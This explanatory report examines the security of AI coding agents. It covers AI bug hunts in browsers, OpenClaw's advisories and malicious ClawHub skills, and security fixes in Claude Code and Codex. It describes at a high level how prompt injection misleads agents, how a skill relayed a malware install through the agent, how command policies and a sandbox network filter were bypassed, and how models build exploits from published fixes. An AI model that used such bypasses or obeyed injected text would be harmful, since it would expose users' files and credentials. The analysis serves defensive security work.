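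Estimating the rate of flaws in shipped code from a benchmark requires allowing for how rarely the risky situation arises and how often somebody catches the mistake. For example, if one change in 50 is of the kind a benchmark tests, an agent gets 40% of those wrong, and reviewers and automated tests catch half of the errors, then 0.4% of all changes would ship with such a flaw, a hundredth of the benchmark rate. The one in 50 and the half are invented, and nobody has good values for either. A benchmark percentage also doesn't reflect how many changes a team makes.

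### Flaws per change in mature projects

No study has yet measured whether AI-written changes to a mature, well-tested project contain more or fewer vulnerabilities than human ones. Many Anthropic employees believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026, but they were judging overall quality rather than security, and their employer sells Claude. The study by He and colleagues counted warnings rather than vulnerabilities, and the applications that Deng and colleagues audited were mostly new and had few human contributors. In the C and C++ experiment, the researchers chose 20 places where human developers had failed, so an agent's 91% there doesn't show how it compares with people in ordinary work.

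A direct comparison would trace each vulnerability in a project back to the change that introduced it and compare the rates for AI-written and human-written changes in that project. Many agents sign their commits, so some changes are already labeled. But people choose which tasks to give an agent. Agents will look safer than they are if people keep the delicate work for themselves, and less safe if people give them large changes. Most code at the AI companies now also has mixed authorship, with a person directing and a model writing.

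Time is another obstacle, as it was in the early Firefox comparison. Most agent-written code is less than two years old, so a count made today would miss most of its flaws if people still found them as slowly as they used to. AI-assisted searching shortens the wait, and a company could shorten it further by having the same strong model audit agent-written and human-written changes as soon as they merge. To keep the choice of tasks from skewing the comparison, the company could assign a random sample of ordinary tasks to people working without agents and the rest to agents, with the same reviewers for both. Fewer and fewer companies could run this experiment, because it requires engineers who still write code by hand.

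## What does this evidence predict for agent products?

Until someone runs that experiment, forecasts for agent products have to rely on evidence from conventional software. The most reassuring finding is that freezing Firefox's code for a year spared users only about a tenth of the disclosed flaws, but agent products lack most of the conditions behind that result.

### How agents differ from browsers

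Freezing Firefox helped little because most of its known flaws were in old code. Claude Code came out in February 2025, so it is now about as old as the oldest rapid-release code was when the Firefox study ended. By that study's standards, the whole product is new code. If an agent product doubles in size in a year and people find flaws in old and new code at the same rate per line, a copy frozen at the start of the year would avoid about half of the flaws found at the end of it, but would also lack that year's new defences.

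Firefox code also spent about 12 to 18 weeks in preliminary versions, which millions of people used. When developers ship a change to an agent product within days of writing it, the change gets no such trial.

New features in a browser mostly help it do the same job, while an agent becomes more useful by gaining access to more things, such as a mailbox or a company database. Because the model can combine its tools, two harmless tools can be dangerous together. An agent that reads web pages but can't send anything can't leak its owner's data, but if it later gains the ability to send email, a hostile page may be able to make it leak that data. Going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Most pairs are harmless, and one good permission rule can cover many of them, but a reviewer who reads only the new tool's code may miss a dangerous pair. Google's *Stronger with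 every update* (2026), an account of security work on Chrome, describes a similar problem in ordinary software, where a small change in one place can make safe code elsewhere vulnerable.

The biggest difference between agents and browsers is prompt injection. A hostile web page normally needs a programming mistake in the browser to take control, and patching that mistake blocks the attack. Text can mislead an agent even if its code has no mistakes. The vendor can train the model to resist known tricks, but attackers can reword them, so no single patch ends the weakness. In the formula for open vulnerabilities, this weakness lasts as long as the product does, however often the vendor releases updates.

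Browsers face a related problem because they run code from strangers' websites. Their makers assume that attackers will sometimes take over the part that displays a page, so they confine that part in a sandbox. According to Mozilla, a single serious flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. Mozilla's *Firefox Security Response to pwn2own 2025* (2025) reports that two groups at the 2025 Pwn2Own hacking contest broke into the part of Firefox that displays pages, but neither escaped the sandbox. Agent developers can likewise assume that someone will mislead the model. But a browser can block web pages from reading the user's files because pages don't need them. A coding agent has to read and change files to do its job, so its sandbox must allow some of what an attacker wants.

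### The AI bug hunts of 2026

AI models have also changed how quickly people find flaws, so the older studies are a weaker guide. Mozilla and Google both built systems in which models search browser code for possible flaws and test whether they are real. Anthropic has used Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source projects and gives selected organizations early access to the model through Project Glasswing. A post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) quoted early results from Anthropic's public dashboard.

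| Search | Flaws | Oldest example given | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, April 2026 | 423 fixed | 20 years | all fixed, with over 100 people contributing code |
| Chrome, versions 149 and 150 | 1,072 fixed | over 13 years | 1–2 days from triage to release |
| Open-source projects, to May 22, 2026 | 1,596 reported in 281 projects | no data | 97 known to be patched |

Of the 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, meaning that normal use of the browser could trigger them. Chrome's total was higher than that of its previous 23 major versions combined, which covered nearly two years. Developers could hardly have introduced so many flaws in eight weeks, so most were probably older.

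The open-source figures look worse. In the blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that developers had patched so few of the flaws and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Timing explains part of the low patch rate, because Glasswing began only in April and the industry convention that Anthropic describes gives developers 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, according to Open Source For You's *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery*. A volunteer project can't put over a hundred people on repairs, as Mozilla could.

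These searches are clearing old flaws, but they have not finished. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla's argument that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Mozilla has fixed over seven times as many security flaws since February as in the same period of 2025, according to Antipov's Russian news report *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (2026). Yet in November, nine months into this work, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more unknown flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026)). OpenAI has a model to promote, but Mozilla has begun shipping updates, which supports the claim. Flaws may therefore remain even when one model finds none. Changes to the code can also introduce new flaws.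 Google says that scanning the whole program can't keep pace with Chrome's development, so it also scans each change.

The CVE count won't show when the old flaws run out, because it also depends on how flaws are reported. Firefox 150 had 41 CVE entries in April, and Firefox 159 had 167 in October, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Between those releases, Mozilla stopped grouping the memory flaws that its own staff find and began giving each one its own advisory (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026).

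### What is left of the honeymoon

The honeymoon effect comes from *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010), a study of 700 releases of 38 popular programs from before 2008. In 62% of releases, the time from release to the first known flaw was longer than the time from the first flaw to the second. A steady rate of discovery would give about 50%. The median time to the first flaw was 110 days. In 77% of releases, the first flaw also affected earlier versions, and the honeymoon effect was stronger when the first flaw was in new code. One old flaw can be the first known flaw of several versions, so the 700 releases are not independent cases. Still, the pattern fits the explanation that attackers need time to learn a program.

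Models have cut that learning time. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview had a working attack on one of the flaws within an hour, 18 days before Firefox shipped the fixes. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the attack was on the engine alone, outside the full browser. In October, Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported a harder test. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that was not yet public. The same approach cost around $100,000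 on Chrome and failed.

Both experiments started from a published fix, which shows an attacker where to look, so they don't measure how long a flaw in new code goes unnoticed. There are signs that this period has also shortened. Mozilla now gives its own automated tools seven days to find a flaw before outsiders can claim a reward for it, because outside researchers had been racing those tools. Google's scans of new changes blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities in May, before they reached users.

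So AI-assisted search probably both clears old debt and shortens the quiet period. The shorter quiet period helps users if the developer searches first, since the developer can then fix flaws before release. It hurts users if attackers search first, as they can when a project publishes its changes before releasing them. Either way, agent developers can't count on attackers being unfamiliar with their new code.

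### What agent products have in their favour

Vendors of agent products can deliver some fixes faster than browser makers can. After Google releases a Chrome fix, it still has to wait for users to restart the browser. An agent that runs on the vendor's servers has no such delay. Even an agent on a laptop usually relies on a model that the vendor hosts, so the vendor can make the model more resistant to prompt injection without users installing an update.

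Young products are also easier to redesign. A new product can start in a language that prevents most memory errors, while most of Chromium is still in C++, which Google is replacing piece by piece. A small team could also rebuild its permission checks from scratch before thousands of outside integrations depend on the old ones.

Developers of agent products also have the AI search tools, and scanning all of a small program costs less than scanning all of Chrome. Anthropic and OpenAI can use their own strongest models before anyone else has them. A volunteer project may have to wait for access to those models and may not have people to fix the mistakes found. The searches find mistakes in code, so they won't remove prompt injection.

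Finally, attacks have not so far increased in proportion to the number of known flaws. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). But the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days to 80 (Joos, 2026, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*). These data also predate GLM 5.3, which came out in August. AI products, which include tools for building models as well as agents, already accounted for almost 6% of the 495 flaws that attackers were known to have used.

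### Five predictions

The predictions run roughly from the best supported to the least.

1. Quick fixes will protect only users who update. A published fix helps attackers find the flaw, and Xiao and colleagues note that even on Windows computers with centrally managed updates, a patch takes about seven days to reach 90% of devices. The prediction would be wrong if attackers compromised users of the current version of an agent about as often as users of old versions. That could happen if most attacks used prompt injection, which may work equally well on both.

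2. Frequent small releases will do no harm in themselves. Firefox's move to faster releases did not clearly raise its rate of bugs or crashes. Mozilla has since separated cadence from pace of change even more cleanly. Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, announced weekly updates because finished fixes were waiting weeks to ship, and left the quality requirements unchanged. The prediction would fail if an agent team split the same amount of work into more releases and a larger share of its changes then introduced vulnerabilities that reached users.

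3. Fast growth in capabilities will add vulnerabilities, because each new tool brings new code, new sources of hostile text and new combinations with the other tools. If so, changes that add tools or integrations should introduce more vulnerabilities than maintenance changes of the same size. Tracing flaws back to their origin could show that they don't. Researchers would have to allow for the attention that new features attract, since it would make those features look worse than they are.

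4. Review without security expertise will let access-control flaws through. At Chromium OS, reviewers missed most flaws of this kind, and broken access control was the largest category in the vibe-coded applications. Agents' permission checks are access control, and people often judge them from a few changed lines. Finding many such flaws in agent products would prove little, since deciding what is allowed is a large part of what these products do. A better test is whether fewer permission flaws reach users when someone with experience of security fixes has reviewed the change. If specialists made no difference to comparably risky changes, the prediction would be wrong.

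5. Old code will come to dominate. Vulnerabilities in large open-source projects lasted about four years on average, so agent products should slowly build up a stock of old flaws until most new discoveries are in code written years earlier. This is the least certain prediction, because teams with coding agents may rewrite their products before the code gets old, and repeated AI searches may remove flaws within months. It would be wrong if, in an agent product four or five years old, most newly found flaws were in code less than a year old, even though people had searched the old code just as hard. That could be because the old code had become clean or because the new code was very bad, and the number of flaws per change would help tell the two apart.

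## What happened to OpenClaw's security as it grew?

OpenClaw is a good first case for these predictions because its code, its commits and many of its advisories are public. It is also an extreme case, because few programs have grown so fast or attracted so many people looking for flaws.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had founded a PDF software company, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It ran on a Mac, where it carried out instructions sent over WhatsApp. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) traces its rise. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and Steinberger changed the name twice in three days at the end of January 2026. Within four days of the second change, the project had gained 60,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. On March 3 it became the most-starred software project on the site. By August 26 it had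 about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 commits, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

### One developer and his agents

Steinberger wrote much of the early code with coding agents, at one point running about ten sessions at once. He made more than 6,600 commits in January, according to Mofibo's *The creator of Clawd*, the notes to his interview that month on the podcast The Pragmatic Engineer. That is over 200 a day, and reading each for two minutes would have taken him about seven hours a day.

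The interview's title quotes Steinberger: "I ship code I don't read". In the introduction, the host says only that Steinberger no longer reads most of the code he ships (transcript at Versolexis). Steinberger later narrowed the remark further, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that he skips "the boring parts of code", since most software only moves data from one shape to another (StationLM's *OpenClaw*). Even this narrower claim is a security concern, because some of the flaws that researchers later found in OpenClaw were in this sort of code, which took a sender's name from a chat service and compared it with a list.

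OpenClaw had no security response team when it became famous. Researchers at DepthFirst found a flaw in late January, and the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) was warning users by February 4. In mid-February, 3,400 pull requests were waiting and very few people were auditing the code, according to Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. Fort's company sells AI-driven vulnerability research, and its system had found 15 flaws in a couple of weeks. In that same mid-February week, Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced that a foundation would take over OpenClaw.

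### What 470 advisories had in common

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) of Texas A&M University classified the 470 advisories from January 31 to April 15 and described three waves. A coordinated audit produced the first 73, up to February 16. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, while developers were still merging the first repairs, and 247 more came in March and the first half of April. The daily rate was about 4 in the first wave, 12 in the second and 5 in the third.

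| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories in the February count | Advisories by April 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 40 | 121 |
| Messaging channels | link the agent to WhatsApp, Slack and other services | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | decides which commands may run without approval | 46 | 77 |
| Tools | work with files, the browser and programs | 40 | 69 |
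| Sandbox | confines the agent's commands | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | add abilities written by other people | 7 | 28 |
| The model's context | holds the text that the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Other | | 0 | 6 |

Only 2% of the advisories concern the model's context, which is where prompt injection works. The CVE rule on imperfect detection techniques made a low number likely, and Suwansathit and colleagues give another reason. A model misled by hostile text can request an action that the permission checks allow, so there is no faulty line of code to report.

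Most of the other advisories concern permission checks and similar controls. Suwansathit and colleagues trace them to a habit of deciding whom to trust separately in each part of the code. The clearest example is the check on who may give the agent instructions through messaging channels. OpenClaw's owner lists the permitted people, and the code for each of 15 messaging services checks senders against that list. In 13 advisories, the code accepted a display name or username, which an outsider can adopt, instead of requiring the permanent account number. Every service documented the difference, but the developers of each channel made the mistake independently.

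Testing didn't catch this flaw, because OpenClaw's automated test for the Telegram channel was written to pass if matching by username worked. When developers fixed the flaw, they kept the test and reversed its expected result.

The same pattern explains why patching one layer did not fix the others. Fixing the Telegram code does not fix Matrix or Discord. Besides identifying the sender, each channel has to verify that a message really came from the service, keep secrets out of logs, and keep hostile text out of the model's instructions. With 15 channels, those last three problems create up to 45 places to get right. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 name-matching flaws.

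Several flaws in OpenClaw's command policy arose because it judged commands by their text, although the same text can do different things depending on how the shell interprets it. Between February 22 and 24, the developers closed three unrelated ways around the policy in three separate commits, but the policy still judged commands by their text. Claude Code's documentation warns that its own command rules have the same limit.

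Flaws in different layers could also combine. Three flaws, in how the gateway and the agent's tools chose a server to contact and in who could edit the list of approved commands, were each moderate or high in severity. Together they let an attacker run commands on the owner's computer. Each piece of code was reasonable if the others had already done their checks, but no part of the program handled the whole request. Reviewers who read one change at a time would have had trouble spotting the problem, which fits the finding at Chromium OS that reviewers miss most access-control flaws.

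Suwansathit and colleagues did not measure whether haste caused these flaws, and a slow team can also duplicate its checks. But each new channel added another set of decisions, so the flaws probably grew with the pace at which the project took on new services, as one would expect if fast growth in capabilities adds vulnerabilities. Most of the channel repairs only removed a few lines, so doing it properly at the start would have taken little work. One sandbox repair was much larger, adding 691 lines and deleting 6. The developers had relied on the default settings of Docker, the software that runs the sandbox, and had written no checks of their own on the settings that reached it.

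Zhang, Li and colleagues at the University at Buffalo reached a similar view of the causes from the source code. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collects 446 OpenClaw advisories and describes them as ordinary software faults in a program with unusual power over its owner's machine. The team wrote detection rules from the first 229 advisories and tested them on the other 217. Two standard scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, flagged 14% and 22% of those 217 with their usual security rules, and 75% and 67% with the new ones. The new rules also flagged a lot of harmless code, so someone would have to check the results by hand. The detection rates understate how useful ordinary scanners are if the project was already running them, because flaws caught before merging never became advisories.

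### The skills marketplace

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches the agent a new task. OpenClaw users share skills through a marketplace called ClawHub. The agent treats an installed skill as if the user had written it, and at first anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish one. In early February the firm Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Later reports raised the total to 1,184, according to Li and colleagues.

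Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed a skill that supposedly fetched share prices. Its instructions required the user to first install a helper program, which was malware. The agent passed on the request, and the user was likely to comply because it seemed to come from the agent. The user would install the malware directly, so the permission checks would not apply.

The harm from ClawHub skills came from OpenClaw opening the marketplace before it had anyone to vet what strangers uploaded. Release cadence had little to do with it. By April, ClawHub had over 40,000 skills. Advisory counts leave out almost all of this harm, since only 28 of the 470 advisories concern plugins or skills.

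The project has since added automated scanning and moderators, both of which create work for the team. In one month the team closed more than 700 moderation cases, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. Some malware still gets through. On June 25, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a new batch that included two programs for stealing data from Macs.

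### How many of the reports were real

Steinberger gave the project's own figures in a post on the OpenClaw website. Between January 10 and April 30, the project received 1,309 security reports. The maintainers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports that claimed critical severity. They published 13% of those reports, compared with 43% of the rest.

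Steinberger's examples of invalid reports include complaints that the agent runs commands, that plugins execute code and that a mode described as dangerous is dangerous. AI tools made such reports easy to produce, and OpenClaw's fame gave researchers a reason to send them, since a CVE against a well-known product looks good on a researcher's record. Other projects had the same problem. In January the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty because of worthless reports.

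Steinberger has an interest in calling reports invalid, but there is some independent support for the claim that many were. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, read 358 issues with a security label in OpenClaw's public tracker and kept only the 180, about half, that described a concrete concern. These were public issues rather than advisories, and the researchers did not check whether anyone could exploit them.

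OpenClaw's security is harder to judge because it depends on how each user configures it. OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent, and anyone who shares the agent also shares its access. Steinberger cites this design in criticizing *Agents of Chaos*, a February study in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and documented serious failures. He objects that the researchers had switched off the guardrails, given the agents broad access and used no sandbox. In a talk that spring, which AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* summarizes, he made a similar complaint about severity scores. One flaw with the maximum score affected only a restricted way of connecting devices that, he said, hardly anybody used.

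He has a point about the code, but many people do not run OpenClaw as he recommends. In late March, scans found over 500,000 copies reachable from the internet, more than 15,000 of them open to known attacks. Li and colleagues also cite a Microsoft assessment that found most users let the agent take certain kinds of action without asking each time. A maintainer can be right to reject a report that depends on such a set-up, but the people who use it are still exposed.

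According to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), one user ran a small test of version 2026.9.3 in October with a small local model and found that the agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder. OpenClaw's built-in audit had already flagged the cause, a disabled sandbox, as critical. One could call this a vulnerability, an unsafe default or a user ignoring a warning.

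Databases also count different things. Li and colleagues put the April total at over 100 tracked advisories and at least 10 CVEs, but the project itself had published about 470 advisories by then.

### What the maintainers changed

The first change was a written trust model, which sets out what the product is supposed to protect and which behaviour is intended. Steinberger calls it a tool for sorting reports. A maintainer can close a bad report by pointing to a rule in it, but the trust model doesn't fix anything in the program.

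The maintainers also moved features out of the core program into optional plugins, which reduces the code that everybody has to run and the number of outside libraries that code depends on. Steinberger described an attack on Axios, a popular networking library, that affected OpenClaw through its Microsoft Teams or Slack integration even though the project did not use Axios directly.

Releases used to depend on Steinberger alone. A foundation employee now shares the work, and each release goes through scripted checks and a sign-off. Full tests of the agent's behaviour now run on every pull request, whereas before they had to wait until someone could run them on a laptop. The project also runs CodeQL, Semgrep and OpenAI's Codex Security on proposed changes.

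The foundation now has paid staff, Tencent supplies full-time maintainers and NVIDIA has lent engineers, but most of the team still have other jobs. By April, contributors had opened close to 30,000 pull requests in five months, or about 200 a day. In the older studies, reviewers missed more bugs when queues were long. Some people opened hundreds of pull requests at once with automated tools. Others copied existing ones to build up a record of merged work, which maintainers had treated as a sign of trust. The maintainers now value evidence that a contributor understood the change, such as screenshots of tests or the conversation with the coding agent.

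Some of the security changes made OpenClaw worse for ordinary users. Steinberger writes that the team tightened its lists of permitted senders and actions, and accepted regressions (features that stop working) for people running OpenClaw on a single machine at home. Most of the hardening protects against threats in shared deployments, which those people never face. Users complained when the maintainers restricted which folders the agent could reach, and rushed security fixes sometimes broke the product. A little extra work could limit the disruption. For example, requiring account numbers instead of Telegram usernames would have locked out people whose existing settings listed usernames, so developers wrote a repair tool that looked up each username and replaced it with the right number.

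Nobody seems to have counted the regressions, so we can't tell whether the security gains were worth the lost features, or whether a slower schedule would have avoided some of the breakage.

### Flaws found since the spring

Reports slowed during the spring, but valid ones kept coming, often about kinds of flaw the project had already fixed. NixOS, which tracks flaws in the software it distributes, lists a WhatsApp channel flaw that let group membership satisfy a check meant for particular trusted senders. It affected versions from 2026.3.22 until 2026.6.6, so it entered the product after the February repairs to other channels. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53833* records a missing sender check in the channel for QQ, a Chinese messaging service. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) described an approval screen that could cut off a very long command, so a user might approve more than the screen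 displayed. Li and colleagues had already listed four approval flaws in the spring, including one where the screen and the program interpreted a command differently.

OpenClaw 2.0, the largest update so far, came out at the end of August. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, advised users to back up before installing it. The release added a protected store for passwords and keys and a new sandbox for untrusted code. But the store did not encrypt its contents on disk and the sandbox was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register. Version 2.0 also lets several people work with one agent in a shared cloud session, although OpenClaw was designed around one trusted person per agent. The checks that separate users will therefore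 matter more.

The best evidence on OpenClaw's security in late summer is an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI, which employs Steinberger, arranged it through a programme for open-source projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that the programme's engineers check findings before maintainers see them, which spares the project false alarms. The audit confirmed 24 flaws, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarizes the project's announcement. When the project announced the results on September 21, it had already released fixes for the flaws it considered actionable.

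The causes were familiar. Permissions did not carry over correctly from one step of a request to the next, the program had several internal names for the same thing, and it did not always use the same thing it had checked. The auditors also found that revoking someone's access did not always stop a task already running. The flaws were apparently milder than those in the first wave seven months earlier, since the maintainers had published 14 critical advisories by the end of April. But one team's audit covers less than hundreds of outsiders do, and the decisions about trust were evidently still scattered.

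A critical advisory for the iPhone app followed on September 26. According to OffSeq's *OpenClaw for iOS* (2026), the app saved the identity of the gateway it should connect to, but its control screen did not enforce the match. Here too, one part of the product lacked a protection that another part had. Version 2026.7.1 introduced the flaw and version 2026.8.11 fixed it, so users who kept the app updated had the fix before the advisory came out. By October, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* documentation had pages on the trust boundary and on identity and roles, the subjects that had caused the most trouble.

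### Advisories per thousand commits

If OpenClaw's pace had been eroding its security, one might expect the number of advisories per thousand commits to rise over time. In his spring talk, Steinberger cited about 469 published advisories and 30,000 commits. The best later count is from the vulnerability tracker stack.watch, whose *Openclaw Openclaw* page listed 638 CVEs for 2026 by about June 22. The table estimates commit totals for dates without a published figure by assuming a steady pace between mid-April and August 26.

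| Date | Published flaws | Commits | Flaws per thousand commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | 469 advisories | 30,000 | 15.6 |
| April 30 | 535 advisories | about 36,000 (estimate) | about 15 |
| June 22 | 638 CVEs | about 56,000 (estimate) | about 11 |
| August 26 | at least 638 CVEs | 80,000 | at least 8 |

The ratio of published flaws to commits fell. Between mid-April and late June, the project added about 26,000 commits and 169 published flaws, or fewer than 7 flaws per thousand commits. The figures for June and August are probably too low, because some advisories never get a CVE number and the August row leaves out everything published after June. Even so, published flaws clearly grew more slowly than commits.

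This doesn't show that the newer commits were safer. People had had less time to find flaws in them, a problem that also weakened the early study of Firefox. The written trust model may have led maintainers to reject reports that they would have published in February. Fewer people may have been looking for flaws after the initial excitement passed. Commits also vary greatly in size, and a project that runs many agents may split its work into smaller ones. Any of these could lower the ratio without preventing any flaws. The maintainers made most of their changes during the same months, so the trend can't show which changes helped.

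OpenClaw's records show when some flaws were introduced, which a better test would need. The WhatsApp and iPhone advisories each give the first affected version and the first fixed one. For the WhatsApp flaw, the two are about eleven weeks apart if the version numbers reflect release dates. But many advisories, like the one for the QQ channel, name only the fixed version, so someone would have to search the code's history to find when those flaws were introduced.

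## What do the records of Claude Code, Codex and other commercial agents show?

OpenClaw's maintainers published more than 500 advisories in four months. Claude Code and Codex also received dozens of security fixes in spring 2026, but few seem to have had an advisory, so counting them requires reading the release notes.

Backslash Security counted security fixes in the releases of both Claude Code and Codex. The company sells software that tracks which AI agents a firm's developers are running, so it gains if firms worry about old versions. Pik (2026), in *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk*, reviewed every Claude Code release from April to early June, versions 2.1.89 to 2.1.162, and found more than 30 security-relevant fixes. Rapoport (2026), in *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt*, reviewed Codex's 14 stable releases from April 30 to June 18 and listed 12 such fixes. Codex is open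 source, so Rapoport could also read the developers' explanations of what had gone wrong.

### What the fixes repaired

Pik describes eight of the Claude Code fixes in detail. Those eight and the twelve Codex fixes fall roughly into four groups, with some overlap.

| Cause | Example in Claude Code | Example in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged commands | A rule that let the agent search for files also let it delete them and run programs | The command for viewing recent changes ran helper programs chosen by the project on view |
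| Policies that silently failed | One malformed entry made the program discard a company's whole list of allowed and forbidden tool servers | A company's script vetoed a result, but the running program received it anyway |
| Mishandled credentials | The agent could send a user's personal login token to the company's own gateway | Remote control relied on the user's long-lived ChatGPT token |
| Checks added after the feature | The agent could write to files that run when the user next opens a terminal, with no approval prompt | A local connection accepted requests from web pages in the user's browser |

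Like OpenClaw, Claude Code checks commands by their text. It has a guard that is meant to stop the agent from deleting important folders even when the user has approved commands in general. Anthropic repaired this guard in April, because commands that ran automatically under the sandbox were skipping it, and again in May, because it failed to recognise a folder whose name was written slightly differently. Another check stopped analysing very long commands partway through to make the program faster. That flaw had nothing to do with how fast Anthropic was releasing.

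In the Codex example in the first row, even a careful person who used Codex to see what had changed in a stranger's project before trusting it could have run the stranger's code by doing so. OpenAI had an internal security ticket for this problem.

Failed policies mostly harm companies, because an administrator sets a rule for everyone and has no sign that it isn't working. Claude Code's helper agents could connect to tool servers that the company had forbidden, and its search tools returned the contents of files that a rule barred it from reading. In Codex, an administrator's ban on reading a file could lapse when the agent requested more access, and commands that Codex classified as safe could bypass it. In both products the ban blocked the most obvious way to read the file, so a developer who wrote the rule and tried it once would have seen it work. To find the gap, they would have had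 to think of every other way to reach the file.

The credential flaw in Claude Code affected companies that route the agent's traffic through their own gateway, often to monitor it. Many gateways log what they receive, so users' personal tokens may still be in those logs. Updating Claude Code stops new leaks but doesn't remove tokens already logged. A company has to check its logs and replace any tokens it finds, and it will only do that if somebody tells it to. The CVE rules encourage disclosure when people outside the vendor need to act, as they do here.

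The last group bears most directly on speed. Pik writes that every release adds capabilities that the permission checks must be updated to handle, and that the check usually arrives after the feature. One Codex fix fits this pattern well. Codex had two local connections that other programs could use, and only one of them properly handled requests from a browser. Backslash sent the same request to two neighbouring versions of Codex, and the older one accepted it while the newer one refused. This is what one would expect if adding capabilities quickly also adds vulnerabilities.

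The word "usually" is harder to support, because a list of fixes includes only the features that shipped with a missing or broken check. If Anthropic launched a hundred features with complete checks and ten without, the release notes would list fixes for the ten and mention the other hundred only as new features.

### Who gets the fixes

Some fixes in coding agents come with a public notice. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* lists several for Claude Code from 2025, including one for an overly broad list of commands that ran without approval. The Hacker News (2025) reported a Codex flaw with a CVE number, in which the program ran commands from a project's settings files without asking. But none of the 12 Codex fixes from spring 2026 had one. According to Pik, the only notice of the Claude Code fixes was a line in the release notes, among lines about features and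 display settings.

This does not harm users who install every update. Claude Code updates itself by default, and according to the 2025 advisories, users on automatic updates had already received the fix. As of June, Codex could notify users of a new version, but they had to install it themselves. Automatic updates also have gaps. People who install Claude Code through certain package managers must update it by hand, and a long-running session keeps the version it started with.

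Careful users are the most likely to run old versions. A company that has vetted a version may pin it, keeping everyone on it until the company approves another. Firms in regulated industries sometimes turn updates off. CyberScoop's *AI's constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* (2026) reports that developers typically wait a week or more before upgrading, because new versions often have short-term performance and stability problems. Pik told CyberScoop that some security teams won't install a version until it has run elsewhere first.

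Waiting before updating is a sensible habit in conventional software, but the number of security fixes a firm misses depends on how fast the vendor releases them. Claude Code had 16 versions in the first half of June, so a firm that waits a week is about seven versions behind. If a firm updates every four weeks, each time to a version that is already a week old, its copy is between one and five weeks out of date, or three on average. At a little over three security fixes a week, the firm is missing about 10 fixes on a typical day and about 16 just before it updates, and each missing fix leaves an N-day vulnerability in its copy.

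Pik and Rapoport both write that they know of no attacks using the flaws on their lists. Many of the flaws also need a second condition, such as a permissive setting or hostile text that the model follows. But attackers can learn from the release notes which version had which weakness, and models can now turn a published fix into a working attack in hours, so staying a week behind the latest version is probably less useful than it used to be. Mozilla offered cautious organizations an extended-support line, which received security fixes without the new features. Claude Code's stable channel runs behind the latest version, so it delays both.

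### An unannounced sandbox fix

Independent researcher Aonan Guan has complained that Anthropic fixed one flaw without mentioning it in the release notes. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* gives both Guan's account and Anthropic's.

Claude Code's sandbox filters network traffic to allow only approved hosts. Guan found that the filter and the operating system could interpret the same host name differently, so the filter could approve one destination while the computer connected to another. An attacker who had already misled the model with hostile text could have used this flaw to send out passwords and keys. The flaw had existed since Anthropic made the sandbox generally available on October 20, 2025.

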